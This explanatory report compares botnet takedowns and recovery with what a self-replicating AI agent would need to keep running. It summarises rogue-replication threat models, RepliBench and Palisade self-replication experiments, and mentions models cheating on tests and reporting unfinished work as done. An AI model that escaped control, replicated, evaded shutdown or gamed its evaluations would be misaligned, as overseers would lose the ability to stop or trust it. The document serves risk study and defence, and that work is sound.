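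Some systems keep outdated records on purpose. Maven Central, a public library of Java code, links many of its publishers' names to internet domains. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) found 4,842 of these links to domains that had expired. The links will remain permanently, even though the publishers no longer hold the domains, because Maven Central guarantees that its records do not change. This guarantee protects programs that need old code.

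Researchers at watchTowr blame the problem on how easy it has become to acquire an address. A domain costs a few dollars and a storage bucket even less, so organisations take them on without considering who will maintain them. The company could not keep the addresses it had acquired for its own studies forever, but releasing them would have put the machines that still used them at risk. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, agreed to take over the web-shell domains. Amazon took almost all the buckets and made their names unavailable.

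Alowaisheq and colleagues recommend that defenders monitor traffic to a seized domain and release it only when infected machines have stopped contacting it. For the most harmful domains, they suggest that the registries that run endings such as .com and .org reserve the names permanently, so that nobody has to renew them and no later group can use them to take over old infections. But a reserved name that points to no server would not remove any malware. French and US authorities could delete PlugX only because somebody was running a server at its old address.

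## How long takedowns last

After a successful takedown, a botnet's malware usually stays on the infected machines, but its operator can no longer maintain it or send it orders. Many botnets have become active again within days or months. In almost every well-documented case, people rebuilt them, so these returns are weak evidence that botnets can recover without upkeep. Botnets whose main operators gave up or went to jail have mostly not returned, although there are few such cases.

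### Kinds of takedown

Police and technology companies most often take down a botnet by seizing its servers or domain names, which they can switch off or use as sinkholes. In January 2021 investigators from several countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that there were several hundred servers, which Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners had spent nearly two years mapping. According to Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, the investigators also sent information to computer emergency teams around the world so they could start notifying victims.

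Seizing a server leaves the malware on infected machines. With a court's permission, authorities can send those machines a command to delete it, as the FBI did with PlugX.

Internet companies can also disconnect a hosting company that serves criminals. All of its customers lose their servers at once, but they can often rent new ones elsewhere within days.

Arresting a botnet's operators mainly removes the people who would rebuild it, and does nothing to the infected machines. Arrests are often impractical because the operators live outside the investigating police's jurisdiction.

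Some operations combine several methods. In June 2026, Europol and national police forces acted against the malware services SocGholish, Amadey and StealC by freezing money and servers, cleaning hacked websites and recovering 27 million stolen login credentials (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*).

### How soon the networks returned

The table counts a network as returned if it resumed work or its operators replaced it with a new version. The table includes DDoS-for-hire sites, which sell floods of traffic that can knock a victim offline.

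| Target | Date | Action | Return | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, a hosting company | Late 2008 | Disconnected | Spam rose again within days | None known |
| AS Troyak, an internet provider | March 2010 | Disconnected | Less than a day | None known |
| Kelihos, version 1 | September 2011 | Sinkhole | New version within six months | None known |
| Kelihos, version 2 | March 2012 | Sinkhole | New version within eight months | None known |
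| Dridex | October to December 2015 | Sinkhole and clean-up | Activity did not stop | One operator |
| Dorkbot | December 2015 | Sinkhole and seizure | Brief drop in activity | None known |
| Kelihos, final version | 2017 | Sinkhole and arrest | No known return | Main operator |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Servers taken over | About ten months | Not the leaders |
| 48 DDoS-for-hire sites | December 2022 | Domains seized | 25 returned, typically in 19 hours | Seven people |
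| 11 DDoS-for-hire sites | May 2023 | Domains seized | All returned, typically in 42 hours | None known |
| Glassworm | May 2026 | Control channels cut | Too early to judge | None known |
| Sality | August 2026 | Sinkhole and seized domains | Too early to judge | None known |

AS Troyak provided internet access to dozens of servers used for ZeuS, a program that stole bank logins. When the provider went offline, criminals lost contact with up to a quarter of the world's ZeuS-infected machines, by Cisco's estimate. Robertson (2010), in *Huge 'botnet' amputated, but criminals reconnect*, reports that the servers were back online the next day through another provider. The criminals may have expected the shutdown, because traffic to their 68 control servers had jumped the weekend before. Cisco thought they were directing infected machines to new servers. Nobody has said publicly who disconnected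 AS Troyak, and the criminals may have done it themselves.

The McColo figure is less direct. Worldwide spam fell by half almost as soon as the company lost its internet connection, then began to rise again within days. The rise could mean that McColo's customers had found new servers or that rival spammers had taken over their business.

Several other well-known malware networks came back within weeks or months of a takedown, while their leaders were still free. They include GameOver Zeus, TrickBot, Glupteba, Qakbot, Lumma and DanaBot. But Rustock, a spam botnet, did not return after Microsoft and US marshals seized its servers in 2011, even though police had not arrested its operators.

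### What happened to the DDoS-for-hire sites

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on recovery. It covers DDoS-for-hire sites, which are businesses and do not copy themselves, but are still a useful comparison. Police seized dozens of these sites on the same day, and the researchers, some of whom were working with the police, could see what each operator did next.

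On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest sites, about half of those operating at the time. American police arrested six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 sites, nine of which had come back after the first seizure.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites seized | 48 | 11 |
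| Sites that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The sites took longer to return after the second seizure, but operators got them running sooner once they had registered a new domain. Vu and colleagues think the operators were better prepared. The 100 per cent return rate in May is less surprising because most of those operators had already shown that they would rebuild.

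The sites that returned on new domains attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than they had on their old ones. The researchers estimated this from commercial web statistics, which they checked against visits to the seized domains.

Vu and colleagues measured attacks from July 2021 to June 2023 using four sets of records. Two came from decoy servers that attackers try to exploit, one from a security company's customers and one from the sites' own published totals. The first seizure reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. The second had no clear effect. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the first seizure may not have caused all of the drop.

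The number of attacks recovered, although the seized sites did not. New, smaller sites opened, and the two largest sites, which accounted for more than half of all the attacks that sites reported, survived both seizures. The total number of attacks is therefore weak evidence about whether any particular site has recovered, just as the total amount of spam is weak evidence about any particular botnet.

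DDoS-for-hire sites also accept automated requests from customers' software, and some of that software kept sending them after police seized the sites. In the spring of 2023, one customer's account was sending about 500 requests a day to a seized site, and the requests resumed that summer. Most were for three-hour attacks on the same few victims. The customer, probably a reseller, apparently had not noticed that the attacks were no longer happening.

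The National Crime Agency also tried deterrence, spending a few thousand pounds between December 2017 and June 2018 on search advertisements warning people in Britain that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements ended.

### Three malware operations in 2015

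Download records show whether a malware operation is still reaching new machines after a takedown. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, taken on one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. The records include three operations that the authorities acted against in late 2015.

Dridex was malware that stole bank logins. Police first arrested one of its operators and set up a sinkhole. A second campaign, which began on 9 October and lasted two months, combined a sinkhole with removing the malware from infected machines. Dridex became more active during this second campaign, and at its busiest used servers in up to 35 countries. It declined only in the second half of the study. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have expanded in retaliation or because they expected to lose servers. But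 only two of the weekly samples came before the second campaign, so Dridex may already have been growing.

A takedown around 3 December sinkholed and seized servers used by Dorkbot, a worm that stole data and installed other malware. Dorkbot's use of servers fell sharply but briefly, with no visible lasting effect. Its activity was so erratic before and after the takedown that even the brief fall may have been a coincidence.

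In the third operation, around 18 November, Russian police moved against the operators of Dyre, malware used for bank fraud, seizing equipment and making arrests in Moscow. Dyre was often installed by Upatre, a program whose only function was to install other malware. Upatre's activity dropped sharply after the arrests, but a few months later it was spreading through a different set of servers. Upatre had also delivered other malware, so people other than Dyre's operators had reasons to keep it going. Dyre appears too rarely in the records to show whether the arrests ended it.

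These results describe attempts to spread, and the number of machines already infected could have changed differently. Weekly samples could also miss an outage of several days. Ife and colleagues knew little about which servers the authorities had seized, so they could not separate the effect of a takedown from other changes.

They also summarise an earlier study of spam, by Edwards and others, which covered more takedowns and estimated their effects on individual internet providers. Most takedowns made little difference after six weeks. The effects lasted longest when the authorities seized something. The DDoS-for-hire seizure also reduced attacks for about six weeks, but the two studies measured different things and the match may be a coincidence.

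### Botnets without central servers

Machines in a peer-to-peer botnet such as Hajime pass orders to one another, so defenders cannot disable the botnet by seizing one server. In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared twelve versions of such botnets. The shortest-lived family had lasted eight months and the longest-lived, Sality, about five years.

Design did not fully explain how long these botnets lasted. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived families, but researchers found that it would be fairly easy to disrupt. It may have survived simply because nobody had seriously tried to disrupt it.

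Rossow and colleagues tested ways to disrupt the botnets active in late 2012. They judged Kelihos and ZeroAccess to be vulnerable, and Sality and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus to be highly resistant. In small tests, they cut single machines off from the rest of the botnet, but they did not try to break up a whole network. Machines that others could still contact soon rejoined without help from the botnet's operator, while those that others could not contact, such as those behind some home routers, might stay cut off permanently.

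This is the clearest example of a botnet recovering by itself, but it only shows recovery from small breaks. If defenders isolate nearly all the machines at once, few are left to reconnect the others.

Defenders dismantled the Sality botnet on 31 August 2026. Sality dates from at least 2003, and its peer-to-peer version from early 2008, so that version had run for more than 18 years. In *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, Kapko (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike cut infected machines off from one another while authorities seized Sality's domains. Europol says the police work dates back to 2017.

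Sality was maintained during its long life, so it is not an example of survival without upkeep. It had an operator, who used it to distribute malware, and one of its peer-to-peer versions fixed a serious flaw in another. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* describes the suspected operators as Russian, but the authorities have not named them.

It is unclear how far Sality had shrunk before the takedown. Europol had linked 11 million internet addresses to Sality over the years, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), but news reports gave this as the number of infected devices. Europol put the peak at up to one million machines. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* reports just over 15,000 infected machines for the operation in August.

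Rossow and colleagues had measured Sality's size in two ways in November 2012. They recorded about 1,008,000 addresses in a day by waiting for infected machines to contact them, but found only about 24,500 by asking machines for their contacts. If CrowdStrike's figure is comparable with the larger count, Sality had shrunk by more than 98 per cent in under 14 years, with a half-life of about two and a quarter years. If it is more comparable with the smaller count, the fall was only about 39 per cent.

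### The takedowns of 2026

The largest botnet in this year's announcements was run from servers in the Netherlands. The Dutch government's cyber security centre (NCSC, 2026) said that 200 servers controlled at least 17 million infected devices. The Hacker News (2026) lists computers, tablets, smartphones and household devices among those infected. Police seized several of the servers as evidence, and the hosting company took the botnet offline.

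The 17 million figure describes the botnet before the shutdown. The NCSC did not say whether it had counted devices or addresses, or how many devices were cleaned or still infected afterwards. Turning off the servers would not have removed the malware, so many of the devices probably remained infected.

Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers through the shared code they use, received orders through four separate channels. CrowdStrike, working with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut all four at the same moment on 26 May, according to its report *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026). If only some had been cut, the operators could still have sent new malware.

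Other operations went after companies accused of profiting from infected devices. In July the FBI and Google took down the Popa botnet and NetNut, a network that relayed customers' internet traffic through other people's devices. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, links both to devices infected with variants of Mirai. In November Google and its partners acted against XCPE, the botnet of Android TV boxes that investigators attribute to the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* that Google has also banned the company.

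None of these takedowns is old enough to count as permanent. Emotet came back after about ten months. CrowdStrike considers the old Sality network beyond recovery, but its operator could still build a new one.

### Who rebuilt the networks

To bring a DDoS-for-hire site back after a takedown, its operator had to find a new domain, set up the site again and tell customers where it was. Vu and colleagues followed these steps through domain records and the sites' Telegram channels. Many operators also deleted their records for safety and gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption.

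Botnet operators restored or replaced their networks after takedowns. Somebody had to connect AS Troyak's servers to a new provider. After researchers captured the first two versions of Kelihos, new versions appeared with much the same design. The operators of BADBOX and Kimwolf also built replacements. Old copies of Emotet cannot explain its return, because police had already used the captured servers to delete the malware.

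Much of the work of recovering from a takedown was routine, such as renting a server, registering an address and installing existing software. DDoS-for-hire operators often finished it within a day. An AI agent that could do the same work could recover from the loss of a server without a human operator.

If people are responsible for these recoveries, networks should return less often when those people are gone. Kelihos is the best comparison, because defenders disrupted it both while its main operator was free and when he was arrested. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies him as Pyotr Levashov, who was also behind two earlier botnets, Storm and Waledac. Storm appeared in January 2007, Waledac in December 2008 and Kelihos in late 2010. While Levashov was free, a new version of Kelihos appeared after each of the sinkholes in 2011 and 2012.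 Police arrested him in 2017 as defenders set up another sinkhole, and no successor is known.

One person's career is weak evidence for a general rule. The 2017 sinkhole may also have been more thorough than the earlier ones, or spam may have become less profitable. But in the earlier sinkholes, researchers also captured the versions they targeted. The most obvious difference is that Levashov remained free after those sinkholes but not after the 2017 one.

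Other arrests had mixed results. Dridex continued after police arrested one operator, presumably because others remained. Andromeda's alleged mastermind was arrested in 2017, but another group used some of the botnet's old infections five years later. An arrest therefore seems most likely to end a botnet if few other people can run it and nobody else can take over its addresses.

Some operators leave by choice. Conficker's operators abandoned it in 2009, and no new version followed. Of the 48 DDoS-for-hire sites seized in December 2022, 23 never returned, although their operators could presumably have bought new domains as easily as the others did. Two of these operators offered their domains and source code for sale or looked for freelance work. One told customers that illegal income had become risky and unsustainable.

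Rustock is the main exception, since it did not return even though its operators were free. They may have decided that rebuilding was not worth the cost or the risk.

When nobody rebuilds a botnet, its infections can remain for years. Vu and colleagues cite a study that found many routers still compromised by the VPNFilter malware two years after the authorities had disrupted it.

### Why these cases may be unusual

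Defenders tend to target botnets that are large, harmful and well run. The operators of these botnets probably have more money and more reason to rebuild than most. Ife and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to botnets that nobody tried to take down.

How recovery is measured also matters, because a list of which names reappeared does not distinguish a nearly full recovery from a nearly complete failure. LockBit, a group that locks victims' files for ransom, was back a week after an international police operation, and Vu and colleagues count this as evidence that takedowns wear off. The DDoS-for-hire sites came back even faster but kept only a fraction of their visitors.

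Return times are also uncertain. Researchers usually learn of a new version when it infects someone or tries to, which may be weeks after its operators began work on it. A network that seems not to have returned may be running under a new name, as Storm did when it returned as Waledac.

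## What an AI agent needs to keep running

An AI agent that copied itself would have to do the same routine work that botnet operators do after a takedown, but without human help. It would also need a language model to decide what to do. Large models run on expensive hardware, so the agent would have to find such hardware or pay a company that owns it.

### What has to be renewed

Once a simple bot is on a device, the device's owner unknowingly supplies most of what the bot needs. The table compares this kind of bot with two kinds of AI agent. One carries its own model weights from machine to machine. The other copies only its instructions and notes, and sends requests to a model running on a company's computers.

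| Need | Simple bot | Agent with its own weights | Agent that calls a company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A little of the owner's device | Enough fast memory for the weights, and processors to run them | A small server |
| Access to a model | None | Comes with the weights | An account that the company keeps open |
| Money | Little or none | Rent, or hardware and electricity | Rent, and a fee for each request |
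| Identity checks | Only for its operator's servers and addresses | For rented machines and financial accounts | The same, and perhaps for the model account |
| Working tools | Its own fixed code | Command line, browser and online services | The same |
| Stored notes | A few settings | A record of its tasks, accounts and deadlines | The same |

Memory is the hardest of these needs to reduce. A model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, usually take two bytes each, and all of them must fit in the fast memory of the processors that run the model. A model with 9 billion parameters needs 18 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. A model with 500 billion needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the memory needed by three quarters but usually makes the model somewhat less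 accurate.

Bills for hardware arrive whether or not the agent is earning. If an agent has savings of M, costs c an hour to run and earns r an hour, its money lasts for

M/(c − r) hours

An AI agent that rents eight processors at $1 an hour each, earns $5 an hour and has $1,000 will run out of money in about two weeks. If it earns $8 an hour, it can continue indefinitely, and if it earns more, it can pay for copies. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) treats this break-even point as one of the main conditions for self-replication and uses the same illustrative price of $1 an hour.

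An agent that has money may still be unable to spend it, because it has no legal identity. Banks and many other financial companies must run "know your customer" checks to confirm who their customers are, and companies that rent out computers may also ask for identification. A human operator can pass such a check with a passport. A company that becomes suspicious later can still close the account.

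The agent's tools also change. It uses websites, command-line programs and online services that other people maintain, so it faces the same risks as any program with many dependencies. What it has learned about them also goes out of date, as the repeated tests in *Knowledge as Code* showed.

Finally, the agent needs notes, because a language model doesn't remember earlier sessions and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that runs for weeks must write down what it has done, which accounts it holds and when the next payment is due, and read this back later. If the notes are wrong, the agent may keep running but let its server rental lapse. Early this year the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed this kind of failure among the reasons AI systems could not carry out long cyberattacks alone. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks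 without humans, report finds*, agents lost track of the state of their operation and failed to recover from simple errors.

### Copying a model or copying its instructions

The second kind of agent became a practical concern in early 2026, when OpenClaw became popular. This open-source program turns a language model into an agent that can work for long periods on a user's behalf. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, published that spring, points out that everything distinctive about one of these agents is contained in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes, which describe its character and goals. The rest of the software is free to download, and the model stays with the company that runs it.

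An agent of this kind can send a copy of itself in less than a second over a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, even if its history and task lists bring the files to a megabyte. A terabyte of weights would take more than nine days on the same connection.

In the epidemic model, faster copying raises b, the rate at which each copy produces others. A population of these agents could therefore survive heavier losses than a population of agents that have to move weights. One reader of the essay expects these agents to produce many poorly funded copies instead of a few well-funded ones, because today's agents are bad at holding on to money. Each copy would have less time to start earning before its money ran out, but one copy's mistake would not ruin the others.

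The essay's author expects these agents to appear before ones that steal and run their own weights, but to do less harm. The author compares them to computer viruses, which waste time and money but don't threaten civilisation. In the discussion below the essay, the author put the chance that they would cause serious harm in 2026 at less than 20 per cent, not counting scams that people start.

*Personality Self-Replicators* also notes that copies can change as they spread, since an agent only has to edit its text files. Edits that help a copy stay online will become more common, whether or not any agent planned them. But the agents cannot become much more capable than the model they call, and the company that provides the model decides which models to offer.

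### When a company cuts off its model

An agent that calls a company's model can no longer reason once the company closes the agent's account. Its files stay on the server, and the surrounding program may keep sending requests that fail, much as PlugX kept contacting an address that no longer answered. Without a model, the agent can't work out how to reconnect, so it survives only if another model was already available to it.

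AI companies regularly replace their models. A human customer reads the announcement and changes a setting, but an unattended agent must make that change itself before the old model is retired. If all its copies use the same model and none of them switches, they all stop on the same day, even if the company has never noticed them.

Closing an account targets a single customer, so the company first has to work out which customer is a runaway agent. Model providers together process tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) every day, and the essay's author doubts that these agents' requests would stand out. Hosting and payment companies can also cut an agent off, but they have to identify it too. An agent that hides from all of these companies could last until its model is retired.

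The model's behaviour is another obstacle. One reader who used OpenClaw for research found that it rarely acted without asking permission. This reader thought that the best commercial models could already sustain such an agent, but that their training made them disinclined to do so.

Open-weight models weaken all of these limits. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so retiring a model does not stop an agent that runs on a downloaded copy. The UK AI Security Institute reports that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and that its developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that other people run. An agent that loses access to a commercial model could switch to an open-weight one if it has access to hardware that can run it.

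In spring 2026, *Personality Self-Replicators* still judged open models too weak at long tasks to sustain such agents, which left a few companies with much of the control. That control is probably temporary. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months, depending on the test. If the gap hasn't changed, open models can now do roughly what the best commercial ones could do in the spring.

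The hardware requirement is falling too. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that models are becoming more capable at smaller sizes. An open-weight model still needs hardware to run on, however. An agent that pays a hosting company to run one depends on that company instead of a model provider, although it may have many more companies to choose from. An agent that runs the model itself no longer needs a model provider, but must pay the full cost of memory and processors.

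### METR's search for a decisive barrier

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of whether agents outside human control could multiply to large numbers. In the first stage it describes, developers lose control of a capable agent, for example because someone steals its weights or they release the weights themselves. Copies of the agent then earn money, use it to buy more computing power, and run more copies. Throughout, they have to avoid being shut down.

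METR looked for a barrier that would reliably stop the agents at one of these stages and found none that was decisive. It thought that even a small share of the money people already lose to online fraud could pay for a large population of agents, and that limits on buying processors would not hold everywhere.

A plan can be unlikely to work even if no single stage is a decisive barrier, because the agents must get past every stage. With a 70 per cent chance at each of four stages, they would get through all four 24 per cent of the time. Two of METR's stages, earning money and avoiding shutdown, also last as long as the agent runs, so a small risk of failure each month adds up.

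METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority because it was unclear how much replication would add to the damage. A few capable agents might do serious harm without replicating, and agents that did replicate might cause little.

In a late 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still treated rogue replication as one of two main routes to a serious risk of AI takeover, along with AI that greatly speeds up AI research. METR defined rogue replication by three abilities, the last two of which are upkeep. An agent must be able to acquire the resources it needs to operate independently of people, maintain them, and keep others from shutting them down.

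METR has since focused more on agents inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. An agent that stayed on its developer's computers would avoid most of the costs described here, since the company already pays for the processors, electricity and software, so it would mainly have to go unnoticed.

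### Scarce processors and a growing disadvantage

Much of the case against taking rogue replication seriously appeared before METR's analysis, in the debate that followed Segerie's May 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Segerie argued that an agent that could fund itself, adapt and hide would be almost impossible to eradicate, because it could spread again from a single surviving copy. Segerie estimated a 60 per cent chance that such an agent would start an irreversible loss of human control.

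In the main reply, a critic argued that these agents would operate at the edges of society, constantly fighting attempts to find them. To remain important, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, the police and the companies they dealt with would notice. The critic thought only a superintelligent system could manage all this. People would meanwhile be giving millions of other AI systems sensitive work, which seemed to the critic a greater danger.

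Hardware was central to the disagreement. One participant calculated that a future model with 10 terabytes of weights would probably run on 20 machines with eight H100s each, although the connections between machines might slow it down. At Segerie's price of $1 an hour per processor, those 160 processors would cost about $1.4 million a year. Anyone renting that many would be a substantial customer, and a government that wanted to control such rentals would have relatively few large suppliers to watch.

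The critic thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Others disagreed. Sellers did not track who owned most high-end processors, and millions of gaming computers had usable processors. Checks on renting were also weak at the time. One participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without an identity check. Stricter rules in the United States and allied countries might push the business to countries with looser rules.

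The defenders conceded a good deal about scale. One did not expect rogue agents to obtain even 5 per cent of the world's processors, and thought the agents' position would worsen as governments and manufacturers became more careful about who received new ones. This person claimed only that agents about as capable as people might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world tried.

The two sides were therefore partly talking about different kinds of survival. The critic asked whether the agents could keep up with legitimate AI systems, and the defenders asked whether any copies would remain. Conficker never kept up with newer malware, yet it was still infecting computers eleven years after its last update.

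An agent that has to pay its own running costs, though, can run out of money if it falls behind. Conficker did not have to compete for income. An agent that sells its work competes with legitimate systems that run on newer hardware at a lower cost, and the price of that work falls as those systems improve. An agent that makes its money by fraud faces defenders whose detection tools are also improving. Either kind of agent could keep up by moving to newer open-weight models, but its savings would have to last until it did.

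If governments made the leading AI companies pause development, rogue agents might keep improving and begin to catch up. The critic replied that a world able to impose a pause could also restrict the computing power available to rogue agents. Another participant thought this would be considerably harder than restraining companies, which have offices and employees. The same participant guessed that powerful rogue AI systems might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work.

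Participants also disagreed about whether anyone would try to eliminate such agents. One knew of no law in any country against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeyed the law, and put the chance that humanity would hunt them all down at about 60 per cent. Eliminating them would require many countries to cooperate, and an agent that behaved like a small company might give them little reason to. The PlugX worm is a discouraging precedent, because most of the countries that asked for records of infected networks did not go on to remove it.

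Another commenter thought that people would first run self-sustaining agents as businesses. If an agent can earn more than it costs, its owner can keep the profit and has good reason to pay for more copies. These agents would have human maintainers, who could pass identity checks and solve problems the agents could not. The first long-lived populations of agents might then depend on people much as botnets do.

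### Which tasks were hard in 2025

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, published a set of tests that break self-replication into its parts. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks in four groups:

| Group | What it covers | Results for the best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copying a model out of a protected system | Failed against more realistic defences |
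| Obtaining resources | Getting money and computing power | Good with providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments, but failed every identity check |
| Replicating onto new machines | Installing a working copy that can do the same again | Weak |
| Persistence | Keeping access to the machines and avoiding shutdown | Weak, especially at building a robust set-up from scratch |

The first group matters only at the start, and an agent built on an open-weight model can skip it. An agent needs resources and persistence for as long as it runs. Passing identity checks and keeping a deployment running, which were among the hardest tasks in 2025, are therefore both forms of upkeep.

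AISI tested seven models, which often failed at the identity barrier by drawing crude identity cards out of simple shapes. Its researchers expected this barrier to weaken soon, because image generators had improved since the tests.

The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when AISI used the hardest versions. These scores give the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time on each attempt would still score 52 per cent if its attempts were independent. This scoring is sensible for detecting early signs of an ability, but upkeep requires reliability. An agent that must renew something every month, with one chance each time and a 95 per cent success rate, has only a 54 per cent chance of getting through a year.

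Other features of the tests could have made the models look worse than they were. Some models stopped early or reported finishing work they had not begun. Others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue.

The UK AI Security Institute reported that on 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still good at obtaining money and computing power but still struggled to install copies and keep access to them.

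A model that cannot do the separate tasks in RepliBench probably cannot replicate, but AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world. The tests use simulated banks and hosting companies where possible, and these do not review accounts for fraud a month later.

### Longer tasks in 2026

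RepliBench's 2025 results are more than a year old, and Zhou and Freeman have since reported complete replication in simplified tests. METR's measurements give some idea of how far the more general skills have advanced. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can stay online.

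METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about half an hour. On pessimistic assumptions, METR projected that the time horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that agents at that level were unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources for rogue replication, particularly with police and fraud investigators looking for them.

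METR also had a practical reason for doubt, which was that agents did better on programming tests than in untidy real situations. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. An agent that has to earn its own rent needs to do both kinds of work well.

The next measurements made the reassurance harder to rely on. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, where a model appears to complete a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success (eWEEK, 2026). METR does not consider its test reliable for time horizons as long as the second figure.

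METR estimated that an expert would need more than 20 hours to set up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails. An agent that carries its own weights would need this skill. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail at a task of that length more often than not if the lower estimate of its ability is right, but would usually succeed if the higher one is.

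## How long AI agents have run unattended so far

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long periods. Agents have since run for days without human direction, and one group had been active for about twelve weeks by mid-June. People still did most of the upkeep. They usually supplied the computers and paid for the models, and in the longest trials they repaired what broke.

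| Agents | Length of run | Who looked after them | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that copied itself across four countries | 2 hours 41 minutes | Nobody during the run, but researchers had prepared the machines | The researchers stopped it |
| An AI worm on a closed test network | 7 days, repeated 15 times | Nobody directed it, but researchers supplied the model | The time allowed ran out |
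| Six assistants in a laboratory | 2 weeks | Their owners | The study ended |
| Six agents meant to support themselves | About 12 weeks by mid-June 2026 | Researchers, who paid the bills and made repairs | Still running at that time |
| Agents that broke into Hugging Face | Several days | OpenAI paid for them but did not monitor their reasoning | An unexplained stop for many, lost access for others |
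| A cryptomining agent | Unknown | Criminals | Unknown |

### Copies made in the laboratory

In the earliest demonstrations of self-replication, researchers gave the agent access to the machine it had to copy itself to. In a 2025 study from Fudan University, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

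That paper, which Palisade Research published in May 2026, set a harder task. The agent had to break into a second machine before it could install a model there. Palisade, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran more than 1,000 experiments and counted a copy as working once it answered a request, so the results don't show how long a copy could have kept running.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
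|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |

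The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' computers and could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their scores measure how well they could break into a machine and set up a model on it.

Setting up the model was often the harder part. Claude Opus 4.5 moved the weights to the second machine in 32 runs but got the model to answer in only six. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, moved them in 35 runs and got an answer in 29. Open-weight models that failed at this stage usually ran out of room for text or took too long to transfer the weights. An agent that carried its own weights would have to repeat the transfer and setup every time it lost a host.

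Palisade made the targets deliberately weak. Each had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of a company's usual defences, and the agent already knew which machine to attack. Palisade suggests that the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding machines with suitable processors that an agent can reach and break into.

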